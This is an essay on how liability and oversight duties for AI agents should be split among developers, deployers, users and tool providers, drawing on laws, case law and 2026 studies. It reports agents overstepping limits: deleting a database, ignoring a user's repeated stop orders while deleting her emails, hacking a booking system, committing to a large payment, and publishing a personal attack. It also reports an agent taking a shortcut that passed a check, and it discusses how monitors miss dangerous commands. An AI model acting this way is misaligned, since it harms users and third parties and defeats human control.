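When an agent changes, the developer, deployer and user can each do something the others could not easily do, which is a reason to give them separate tasks. Suppose a developer updates a recruitment agent, and the new version marks applicants down more heavily for gaps in employment. Colorado's law requires the developer to tell the employer about such a change within a reasonable time. The employer can then test the new version on old applications and find that it rejects many more parents returning to work. A recruiter who reviews one of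 these rejections can look at the application itself. With the tasks divided this way, it is also easy to identify the developer's failure if it never sends the notice.

None of these laws covers the whole problem. Colorado's law would not apply to a coding agent that deletes a database, because the agent makes no decision about a person's job or loan. It also excludes a company if someone else built its component into a decision-making system without its knowledge, and this exclusion will often protect the developer of a general-purpose model. Neither Colorado's law nor the AI Act assigns any tasks to private users.

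The AI LEAD Act would leave a larger gap for agents. A deployer would become liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. PocketOS did neither when it left a powerful token where its agent could find it. State negligence law might still apply, but the bill would give a deployer little reason to limit an agent's permissions.

Under the bill, a deployer may have to pay in place of an insolvent developer, but there is no equivalent rule for an insolvent deployer, which is probably the more common problem. Where both contributed to the harm, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole harm, so courts would have to decide what it means when applied to only a portion. If they decide that each party owes only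 its own share, the victim in the earlier example would still lose the deployer's $600,000.

Tool providers get the least attention. Railway could have prevented the PocketOS deletion with a delay, which it has since introduced. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with most of its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. This helps, but an agent may find the interface of a web host that has no such agreement with anyone.

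### Shares that follow the agent's autonomy

An agent that asks before every purchase needs a different division of oversight from one that runs alone for a week. Interface's *AI Agents, Liability and Lessons from the Automated Vehicles Act* (2025) proposes moving responsibility from the user to the developer as the agent becomes more independent.

Interface, a European think tank, takes the idea from British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a vehicle is not criminally liable for how it drives while it is driving itself. Responsibility falls on the manufacturer or software developer instead. Under a 2018 act covering civil claims, an insurer pays the victim quickly and can then recover the money from the company responsible.

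The brief sorts agents into five levels. Agents at levels 1 and 2 do narrow tasks under close supervision, so the user remains mostly responsible. Agents at levels 3 and 4 do much of the planning but still need approval for certain steps, such as payments. A level 5 agent chooses and carries out its own actions with minimal human involvement, often with open-ended access to other systems, so responsibility moves largely to the developer.

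Interface is inconsistent about when responsibility starts to move away from the user. Its summary puts this at level 3, but its later discussion keeps the user in charge at level 3 and moves responsibility only at level 4. An agent that plans a whole trip but asks before paying could fall on either side of that line, leaving it unclear who is responsible for what could be a large sum of money.

The principle is still good. A user who approves each step has a real chance to prevent harm, and one who sees only the result does not. The principle also gives developers a reason to build useful controls. If level 5 agents carry more liability, a developer may prefer to sell an agent that stops before it spends money or deletes files.

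But a developer could also add approval requests that nobody has time to read and then argue that its agent belongs at a lower level. A court would need to ask both whether the control existed and whether the user could realistically have used it.

An agent can also work at several levels during one job. The PocketOS agent seemed to be at one of the lower levels during its routine job, but at the highest when it decided to delete the volume. A single label for the product would not have shown that change. Classifying each kind of action would make more sense, so that an agent might be at level 2 for payments and level 5 for deleting files.

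Interface divides the parties into developers and users. It counts everyone who builds the model, the surrounding software or the agent's other functions as a developer, and suggests that developers should often be jointly responsible. This makes things easier for victims, but deployers don't fit neatly into either category. A company like PocketOS uses the agent and also shapes it through project rules and access. Moving responsibility "to the developer" leaves it largely unclear how Cursor and PocketOS should share it.

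Interface also recognises that users might choose reckless agents if more autonomy meant less liability, so it would still require users to choose an agent carefully and supervise it as far as they can. This duty matters more for agents than for cars, because British regulators have to authorise a self-driving vehicle before anyone can use it on the road, while nobody gives consumers that assurance about an agent. The British system was also largely untested when Interface published its brief in April 2025, since self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads.

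### Each party relies on the others

Sharing a duty can lead everyone to do less. Suppose a developer's filter, a deployer's approval step and a user's final check each catch 90 percent of an agent's bad payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad payment in 1,000 gets past all three. But if each party relaxes because two others are also checking, and each catches only half, one in eight gets through, which is more than the one in ten that a single careful checker would miss.

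Overseers' mistakes are often related. If the approver and the user both read the agent's own summary of a payment, and the summary leaves out the payee's name, they will probably miss the same fraud.

Giving each party a distinct task reduces this problem, provided that no party can excuse neglecting its own task by pointing to another party's. A deployer that never tested an agent should not escape blame because the developer tested it, and a developer that ignored incident reports should not escape blame because the user could have stopped the agent. Courts can already reach this result under ordinary negligence law, since more than one party's carelessness may cause a loss.

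Handovers between tasks are harder to deal with. Colorado lets a developer announce an update in public release notes if it also tells each deployer that the notes exist. A bank has staff who can read the notes and decide what to retest. The owner of a ten-person company may get the same message, not understand it, and reasonably assume the developer would not release anything dangerous. The developer and the small company could then both say they had done their part. A better rule would require the developer to say in plain language which behaviour has changed and what deployers should check.

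### Agents that call other companies' agents

The division becomes much less clear when an agent delegates. Suppose a conference organiser asks an agent built by company X to arrange a speaker's trip. That agent hands the visa application to an agent from company Y, which asks an agent from company Z to translate the speaker's documents. The organiser may never have heard of Y or Z. Z's agent reads 03/04 as 3 April when it means 4 March, so Y's agent requests a visa for the wrong dates and X's agent buys tickets the speaker cannot use.

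Srinivasan argues that current law is designed for one developer, one deployer and one agent, and that this three-company arrangement fits none of its categories well. Product liability has rules for manufacturers that assemble parts, but they are designed for parts chosen in advance, and X's agent chose Y's during the task. Employer liability requires a principal who authorised the work, and the organiser authorised a trip, not a translation by Z. A court could treat all three companies as joint wrongdoers, but only with evidence of what each one contributed. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it does not settle which of them should pay.

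Somebody usually decided that the first agent could call others, though Srinivasan is often right that no human chose the particular combination of agents. X could have limited its agent to partners it had tested, or let the organiser set the limits. Permission to delegate is much like permission to spend money, and a court can hold a company responsible for choosing to grant it without limits.

The lack of evidence is a more serious difficulty. Srinivasan says exchanges between agents are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct. In the example, X might have a record of the wrong visa dates but nothing to show that the mistake began with Z. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because even a complete record of what "agent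 4471" did is useless if nobody can connect that agent to a company.

Engineers have already built some of what this would require. OpenTelemetry, a software project, has published a standard way to record an agent's actions and tool calls. The US standards agency NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026. Srinivasan finds that a legal duty to use such tools is missing. The duty would need limits, since a full log of the speaker's visa application would spread passport details across three companies. A record of the instructions and results, with the personal details removed or locked, would usually be enough to find the mistake.

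Srinivasan also suggests several rules for dividing the loss, including joint and several liability and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. The presumption seems the most useful for oversight, because X would know before any accident that it had to choose its partners carefully and demand logs from them. X could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the organiser's company had insisted on using Y.

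### Indemnities and insurance

Companies can use contracts to change how the law divides a loss between them. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. In the $1 million example, suppose the deployer had enough money to pay and had promised to indemnify the developer. The deployer would pay its own $600,000 and the developer's $150,000. The developer would pay nothing, even though it had caused part of the harm and was the only party able to retrain the model.

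Nguyen and colleagues would let developers and deployers divide the duty by contract, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. Their example is Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model. Interface, however, warns that deployers often carry an unfair share because they have less bargaining power. Both can be right, since Microsoft has bargaining power that a company the size of PocketOS lacks.

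An indemnity can still be useful if it moves the cost of a harm to the party that can prevent it. A developer that promises to cover losses from a faulty update has a good reason to test the update. An indemnity becomes a problem when it makes the customer pay for a fault that the customer can neither see nor repair.

According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, Colorado's SB 189 voids contract terms that protect a party from liability for its own part in a discriminatory decision. The law creates no new joint and several liability, so a victim may still lose the share of a party that cannot pay. The AI LEAD Act would go further in one respect by stopping developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers of any kind of AI system. It would also let a deployer that had paid in a developer's place recover the money from the developer. That right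 would be valuable if the developer were abroad but solvent, though it would be worth little if the developer were bankrupt.

Insurance can provide money for victims, which bans on indemnities do not. Interface suggests adapting Britain's vehicle insurance system to AI agents. This would protect the victim if the deployer were insolvent, without making the user pay $625,000. If the insurer could recover the money from whichever company was at fault, the company that could have prevented the loss would also still have a financial reason to do so.

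The insurer would need to know which company that was. After a car crash, it can rely on operating data that British law requires manufacturers to share. After the speaker's ruined trip, it would have to get records from X, Y and Z. If none of them had kept any, the insurer would bear the cost and eventually pass it on through premiums to all its customers, including those who had supervised their agents well.

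## Who can notice a failing agent and stop it in time

Insurance could pay for the speaker's ruined trip, but someone would still have to prevent the next one. In *AI Agents & Liability*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues ask two main questions about AI agents, one of which is "Who is best able to prevent harms?" The answer depends on what each party's precautions cost and how well they work. The measurements, most of them from 2026, suggest that users catch far fewer mistakes than suppliers assume in their terms.

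### The cheapest precaution

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) argued that judges should ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party would pay for the accidents and decide for itself which precautions to take. Judges would no longer weigh particular precautions, as they do under the Learned Hand formula.

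The cheapest avoider may not be the party that seems to be at fault. The Federalist Society, an American legal organisation, discusses a factory that pollutes the air around a household. If moving house costs less than cleaning up the factory, the household might have to move, even though it was bothering nobody. By the same reasoning, a user who did not create the risk could still have a duty to review an agent's work, but only if the review takes little effort and catches enough mistakes.

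Precautions also affect each other's value. In an invented example, an agent does 10,000 tasks a month for a firm, and one task in 2,000 causes a $50,000 loss. That averages five losses a month, or $250,000. Users can review the agent's work, which takes $30,000 of their time and catches 20 percent of the losses. The deployer can limit the agent's access for $5,000, which prevents 80 percent. The developer can correct the model for $1,000 per customer, which prevents 50 percent. The effects are independent, so each precaution removes the same percentage of whatever losses the others leave.

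| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected losses left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| User review | $30,000 | $200,000 | $230,000 |
| Developer's correction | $1,000 | $125,000 | $126,000 |
| Deployer's limits | $5,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Limits and user review | $35,000 | $40,000 | $75,000 |
| Limits and correction | $6,000 | $25,000 | $31,000 |
| All three | $36,000 | $20,000 | $56,000 |

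User review costs $30,000. It prevents $50,000 of losses if nobody else acts, but only $5,000 once the deployer and developer have both acted. Either of their precautions alone is enough to make user review cost more than it saves. The developer's correction is still worthwhile after the deployer has limited the agent's access, since it prevents another $25,000 of losses for $1,000. A duty on the deployer alone would therefore cost $24,000 a month more than the best combination.

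If the deployer sets no limits on the agent, the user's review becomes worth the effort, and a court using the Learned Hand formula could find the user careless for skipping it. The deployer's neglect would then have created a duty for the user. A court could avoid this result by judging the user as if the deployer and developer had taken their own, less burdensome precautions.

In practice, precautions are rarely independent. Suppose user review catches exactly the 20 percent of losses that access limits cannot prevent, such as refunds to the wrong customer. With the limits in place, review would then prevent all of the remaining $50,000 in losses, more than its $30,000 cost. Review also costs less if it covers only the riskiest tasks. Reviewing 500 of them at $3 each would cost $1,500. If those tasks accounted for the last $25,000 of losses, catching a fifth of those losses would save $5,000.

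### What a person needs in order to step in

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. It identifies four conditions for effective oversight: adequate knowledge of what the agent can do and how it fails, a sufficient view of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a person with a pause button still has to know when to press it.

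In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the range the laboratory accepted as correct. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

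The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also had a quick check for a different analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both legs' movements and looked for opposite waves. If the waves moved together, something had gone wrong earlier. But he described an error this plot would not reveal. Two programming languages number video frames differently, and an agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong frame while the graph still looks plausible.

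These cases support giving some of the duty to professional users, because neither a developer nor a company's IT department is likely to know how a fly walks. They also suggest that the duty would take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Ryo's team also had more reason than most users to examine an answer that looked correct, because it was testing agents rather than relying on them to finish other work.

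Passi and Singh found that the companies building agents tend to provide ways to intervene but neglect the knowledge and observation that overseers need, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what the agent did. They want these companies to let users trace each part of a result to the steps that produced it. They argue that deployers should give overseers time, training, and authority to halt an agent or revoke its credentials. Without this support, the user may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Their findings support a shared duty with separate tasks, because no one party can supply all four conditions.

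### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI division, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. But a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation. The condensed record left out her instruction to wait.

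The programmer Willison reproduces Yue's account and the messages she sent. She asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, adds that she was writing from her phone and had to end the program by hand. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them.

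Yue is an expert, and she was watching and objected within minutes, but she had no stop command that would work even if the model did not follow it. Few users will do better than she did, so the case is strong evidence against a rule that relies on the user's vigilance.

It is less clear who should have prevented the damage. Yue set up the agent's access herself, which made her its deployer as well as its user. She had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read messages but not to delete them. That supports giving deployers a duty to limit access. But many consumers would not know how to set such a limit, or that an agent can lose an instruction. In their case, the developers of the agent's software can prevent the loss more easily, by storing standing instructions outside the conversation and providing a stop control that cuts the connection to the inbox.

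### How often people refuse a harmful action

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its "auto mode" replaces most permission requests with an automated check. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers also became less careful as they saw more requests, refusing about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

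Anthropic's figures also show that the testers would have added little to the check. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to those of the check, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The worked example assumes that such mistakes are independent, so it may overstate how much user review adds.

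Anthropic was defending a change to its product, and the testers, who had no projects of their own at risk, might have taken more care with their own files. But that alone probably doesn't explain a difference this large. The difference supports a duty on the company that builds the agent to install an automated check. In this case that company also developed the model, but where Cursor builds the agent, the duty could fall on Cursor.

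In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. They may read plans more closely than commands, or plans may give them more to disagree with. Either way, the difference gives some support to Desai and Riedl's proposal that agents should explain their plans first.

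People did better in an experiment about everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of these unnecessary actions, while those who could write rules beforehand blocked about 40 percent. The rule writers could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules. When the agent then asked about unnecessary actions, they approved two-thirds of them.

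People in Yan's study may have refused more often than Anthropic's testers did because they faced only 18 requests, each describing the action in plain language. Some approvals may have been sensible. Among those who decided every action, 88 percent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but many travellers would welcome. Yan's results support leaving users some control over matters of preference, but give little support to the idea that a supplier has done its duty once it offers a page of permission settings.

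### What the user's screen shows

A user may approve a harmful action because the agent's request doesn't show why the action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

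Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four designs for the approval screen and gave each person six safe requests and six unsafe ones. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action, participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43 percent when the screen gave the exact details of the action, and to 33 percent when it added the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24 percent with a fourth design, which contained the same facts as the log but connected them to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

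The improvement from the conventional prompt to the log was large. The further improvement from reorganising the log could be due to chance, because the statistical model's estimates ranged from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Participants also took longer to decide with better information, with a median of 33 seconds for the fourth design and 16 for the conventional prompt, and they approved slightly fewer safe requests.

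The same user can therefore oversee an agent poorly or fairly well, depending on a screen that someone else designed. This is a reason to require the agent's builder to provide the information before the user has any duty to act on it.

### Checking finished work

Reviewing a result gives the user more time than approving a command, but people miss many faults here too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of these faults, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

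Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17 percent, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A professional's knowledge of the subject is therefore a better reason to give them a duty to check than their familiarity with the tool.

Participants readily noticed faults that made the tests fail. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, a user who works with a mostly reliable agent will rarely be alert when it fails, and companies could do more good by making faults visible than by reminding people to concentrate.

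Experts can still catch errors that software misses. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes real experiments in which people worked with a lead agent and several specialised ones. The human detected 12 percent of the specialised agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human often noticed results that made no scientific sense. A professional could reasonably have a duty to make a final check that the results make sense, but not to watch every command.

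### What users do in ordinary work

Laboratory tests cannot tell how much freedom people give agents when the work is their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

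Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible and supports Anthropic's view that the law should not require approval for every action. But not every interruption catches a mistake. About 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures show that many users keep some control, but not that they would stop a dangerous command in time.

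Other evidence suggests that people often stop approving actions one by one because they get too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 agent users said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

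An approval in an interaction log is weak evidence that the user understood and accepted a risk. A deployer that sends its staff hundreds of approval requests a day should not be able to pass its oversight duty to them through their approvals.

### What deployers monitor

Many deployers are not yet watching their agents closely. Huang reports that nearly 80 percent of organisations using autonomous AI cannot trace what the AI is doing in real time, and only 28 percent can reliably connect an agent's actions to a responsible person. The essay does not describe who answered the survey, so these figures are only a rough guide. They also describe what deployers do now rather than what they could do. A firm without logging may still be the party that can install it most cheaply, and an oversight duty would give it a reason to do so.

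Many deployers limit risk by keeping each run short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation. Short runs give people less to review, but people still miss much of what they review.

The choice of agent also affects how much of its work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. An accuracy ranking would not show a deployer this difference, so the finding supports a duty to test an agent on the firm's own work before choosing it.

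*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while the agents are working, because comprehensive tests of multi-step behaviour are too expensive for most deployers and nobody can list every possible failure in advance. This argument is only partly convincing, because people often approve dangerous commands. A small firm can still restrict the agent's access, and a developer can spread the cost of more thorough tests over all its customers.

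Automated monitoring seems more promising than asking staff to watch a stream of commands. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that recorded where each of an agent's files came from and compared its next action with the user's instruction. It detected 89 percent of 120 violations. When it could block one agent's actions, the share of cases with unsafe outcomes fell from 43 percent to 5 percent, with little disruption to legitimate work. The software needs rules to enforce, and the deployer usually knows which data must stay inside the firm. These results therefore support making the deployer responsible for this monitoring, though they come from a test set, not a working business.

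People could then concentrate on the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of actions in a sample of its business customers' traffic appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a firm's staff would have to approve only about one action in 125. But Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and a firm whose agent mainly sends emails would have a much higher share of irreversible ones.

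### What developers can see

Developers know most about an agent when they make the whole product. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it says it has no reliable way to group business customers' separate requests to its models into sessions. It also cannot see all of the systems these customers have built. An agent that seems to act alone may have a person checking its work later, and what looks like a financial trade may be a simulation.

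This limits what a duty on the developer could achieve during a task. In the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic's model produced the command, but a developer that saw only the command would not have known whether the volume held test files or three months of reservations. Cursor and PocketOS were better placed to find out. This does not excuse a developer that sells a complete agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

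Developers can also search past sessions for recurring faults. Anthropic did this with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The systems had already picked out suspicious sessions, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Auto mode's users may also have been doing different work. Still, no single customer could have made this comparison, which supports giving developers a duty to look for patterns across customers.

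Privacy terms restrict that search. Anthropic used only sessions from accounts that had let it use their data for training and analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered some business customers agreements not to keep prompts and outputs after responding. An automated check can still examine a request as it arrives, but the developer cannot go back a month later to see how often the same fault occurred. If a customer runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer may see nothing. In both cases, the developer will learn of incidents only if the deployer keeps logs and reports them.

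Outsiders know little about how well developers and agent builders test their products. Huang cites a review of 30 leading agents, which found that 25 had no published internal safety evaluation and 23 had no testing by an outside party. Some companies may have run tests without publishing them, but a deployer cannot use unpublished tests to choose a safer agent. This is a good reason to include disclosure in the developer's duty.

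A developer can also train a model to recognise when it should stop, for example to ask a question instead of guessing as the PocketOS agent did. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The figures do not measure whether it asked at the right moments.

Deployers still need to take care when an automated check is in place. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026, but its Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Anthropic also still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the experiment with paid testers, the check let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, any one of which could destroy the database of a firm with no backups.

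*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If this continues, monitoring by the developer, deployer or user will become less reliable. The deployer's control over access will then matter more, because it works even when nobody has noticed what the agent is trying to do.

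## Who answers when an agent does what nobody asked

When nobody stops an agent in time, someone still has to answer for the harm. Deciding who is hardest when the agent was pursuing its user's goal by a method the user never chose. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class.

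### Frolic and detour

In Joel v Morison (1834), Morison's servant knocked down Joel with a horse and cart as Joel was crossing a street in the City of London. The servant's job was to drive between Burton Crescent Mews and Finchley, but he had gone out of his way to visit a friend. Morison argued that he should not have to pay for an accident off the route, but he lost. Baron Parke explained that a master is liable if the servant strays while on the master's business, even against the master's implied commands, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own".

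Lawyers now call a worker's small departure from the job a detour, and the employer is still liable for it. The employer is not liable for a frolic, which is a large departure for the worker's own purposes.

The cart driver had a purpose of his own, which was to see his friend. The rule could apply to an AI agent in two ways. On Lior's view, an agent has no private life, so nothing it does can be a frolic and the principal is always liable. Alternatively, an agent could count as having left its principal's business whenever its actions stop serving the assigned goal, whether or not it has purposes of its own.

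The problem is different when an agent uses a forbidden method, because it is still pursuing the assigned goal. Parke's rule tends to make the employer liable here, as in Turberville v Stampe, where the master had given the right instructions about the fire and still lost. If a human assistant had hacked the booking system to get an employer into the class, the employer might well have to pay, though a court could find the crime too remote from the job. Treating the agent as an employee would therefore often make users liable for actions they never wanted.

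### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to avoid this result by comparing some agents to independent contractors. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. When two people paint a house together, their plans depend on each other, each adjusts to what the other does, and both know what they are trying to do. Yao doesn't think AI agents share plans in this full sense, but they behave enough like partners that users trust them as such and check them less. Yao wants courts to use the interaction log to find the point at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

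Yao distinguishes pure tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift, and divides joint planning according to who sets the direction.

| Interaction | Example | Legal comparison | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use, in which the user directs each step | A search query | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning, in which the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Booking a flight | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
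| Joint planning, in which the agent recommends and the user acts | A lawyer using an agent's legal research | Professional negligence and negligent misrepresentation | Mainly the user if the agent's uncertainty was clear; the developer may answer if the product hid it |
| Autonomous drift, in which the agent takes up a different goal | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | Frolic and detour | The developer, under strict product liability |

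One incident can involve more than one type, so a court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would put four questions to the log:

1. Did a person set a goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? Yao includes steps that are irreversible, affect third parties, have legal consequences or fall outside the user's ordinary environment.

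If the log links an unauthorised step to the user's goal, the agent has used an unauthorised means and the control test applies. A user who set only the goal is like a customer who hired a contractor, and would generally not be liable. If the log contains no such link, or the agent adopted a new final aim that the user never saw, the agent has substituted a goal. Yao treats this as a frolic, which frees the user completely and makes the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The answer to the fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked for confirmation, but not which category applies.

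The fitness-class hack was a means to the man's goal, so the control test would apply. He would probably not be liable unless he had approved the hack or told the agent to get in by any method.

The frolic rule supports only half of Yao's second result. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the employee remains liable, but the company that trained them years earlier does not become liable. Yao therefore needs product liability to hold the developer responsible, and American courts have not settled how far product liability applies to software.

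### The Davos sponsorship

Yao takes one test case from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

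A sponsorship is an understandable way to get into Davos, so Yao classifies it as an unauthorised means. A general request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment. The developer, tool provider or deployer might be liable if the agent could agree to payment terms without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman might share the liability if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts.

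This seems right about who should have taken more care, because a spending cap is easy to add and Heyneman was asleep. But the organisers wanted payment under a supposed contract, and Yao's framework is about torts, so the control test can't settle whether the agent had bound Heyneman to the deal. If he sued the supplier for the money he paid, he would also face the usual American rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss. The outcome might then depend on the supplier's terms, and some suppliers' terms, such as OpenAI's for its Dots, make the user liable for the agent's transactions.

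### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 Shambaugh, a software maintainer who decides which proposed changes go into a shared program, reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him. The agent ran in a setup like OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog. After Shambaugh rejected its code, the agent wrote the attack and published it without the operator reviewing it first.

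Yao divides the incident into stages, treating the operator's original instructions as joint planning and the agent's turn from the rejection to a personal attack as drift. At the publication stage, the question is why the design let the agent post without confirmation. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer could still be primarily liable for a system that could publish damaging claims without review.

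The case shows that the answer to the second log question depends on how broadly the court describes the agent's goal, and Yao gives no rule for choosing. If the goal was to get the agent's fixes accepted, publicly attacking the person who refused them was a nasty but recognisable way to apply pressure, but the attack did nothing to improve the program, if that was the goal. The same log could support either reading. The agent's stated subgoals may not help much, since a model's written reasons don't always match what produced the action.

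The choice between the two categories would matter more to the companies than to the user, who is largely free of liability in both. A developer would want the court to find that the agent used unauthorised means, because the deployer might then be liable instead. The deployer would argue that the agent had substituted a goal, which would make the developer strictly liable.

### Who stands behind the contractor

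A customer who hires a contractor can usually escape liability because the victim can sue the contractor. An AI agent cannot be sued, so if the user isn't liable, the victim needs someone else to sue. Yao places liability on the "developer or deployer who constructed the agent's unconstrained capability space", and compares that company to one that gives a contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use.

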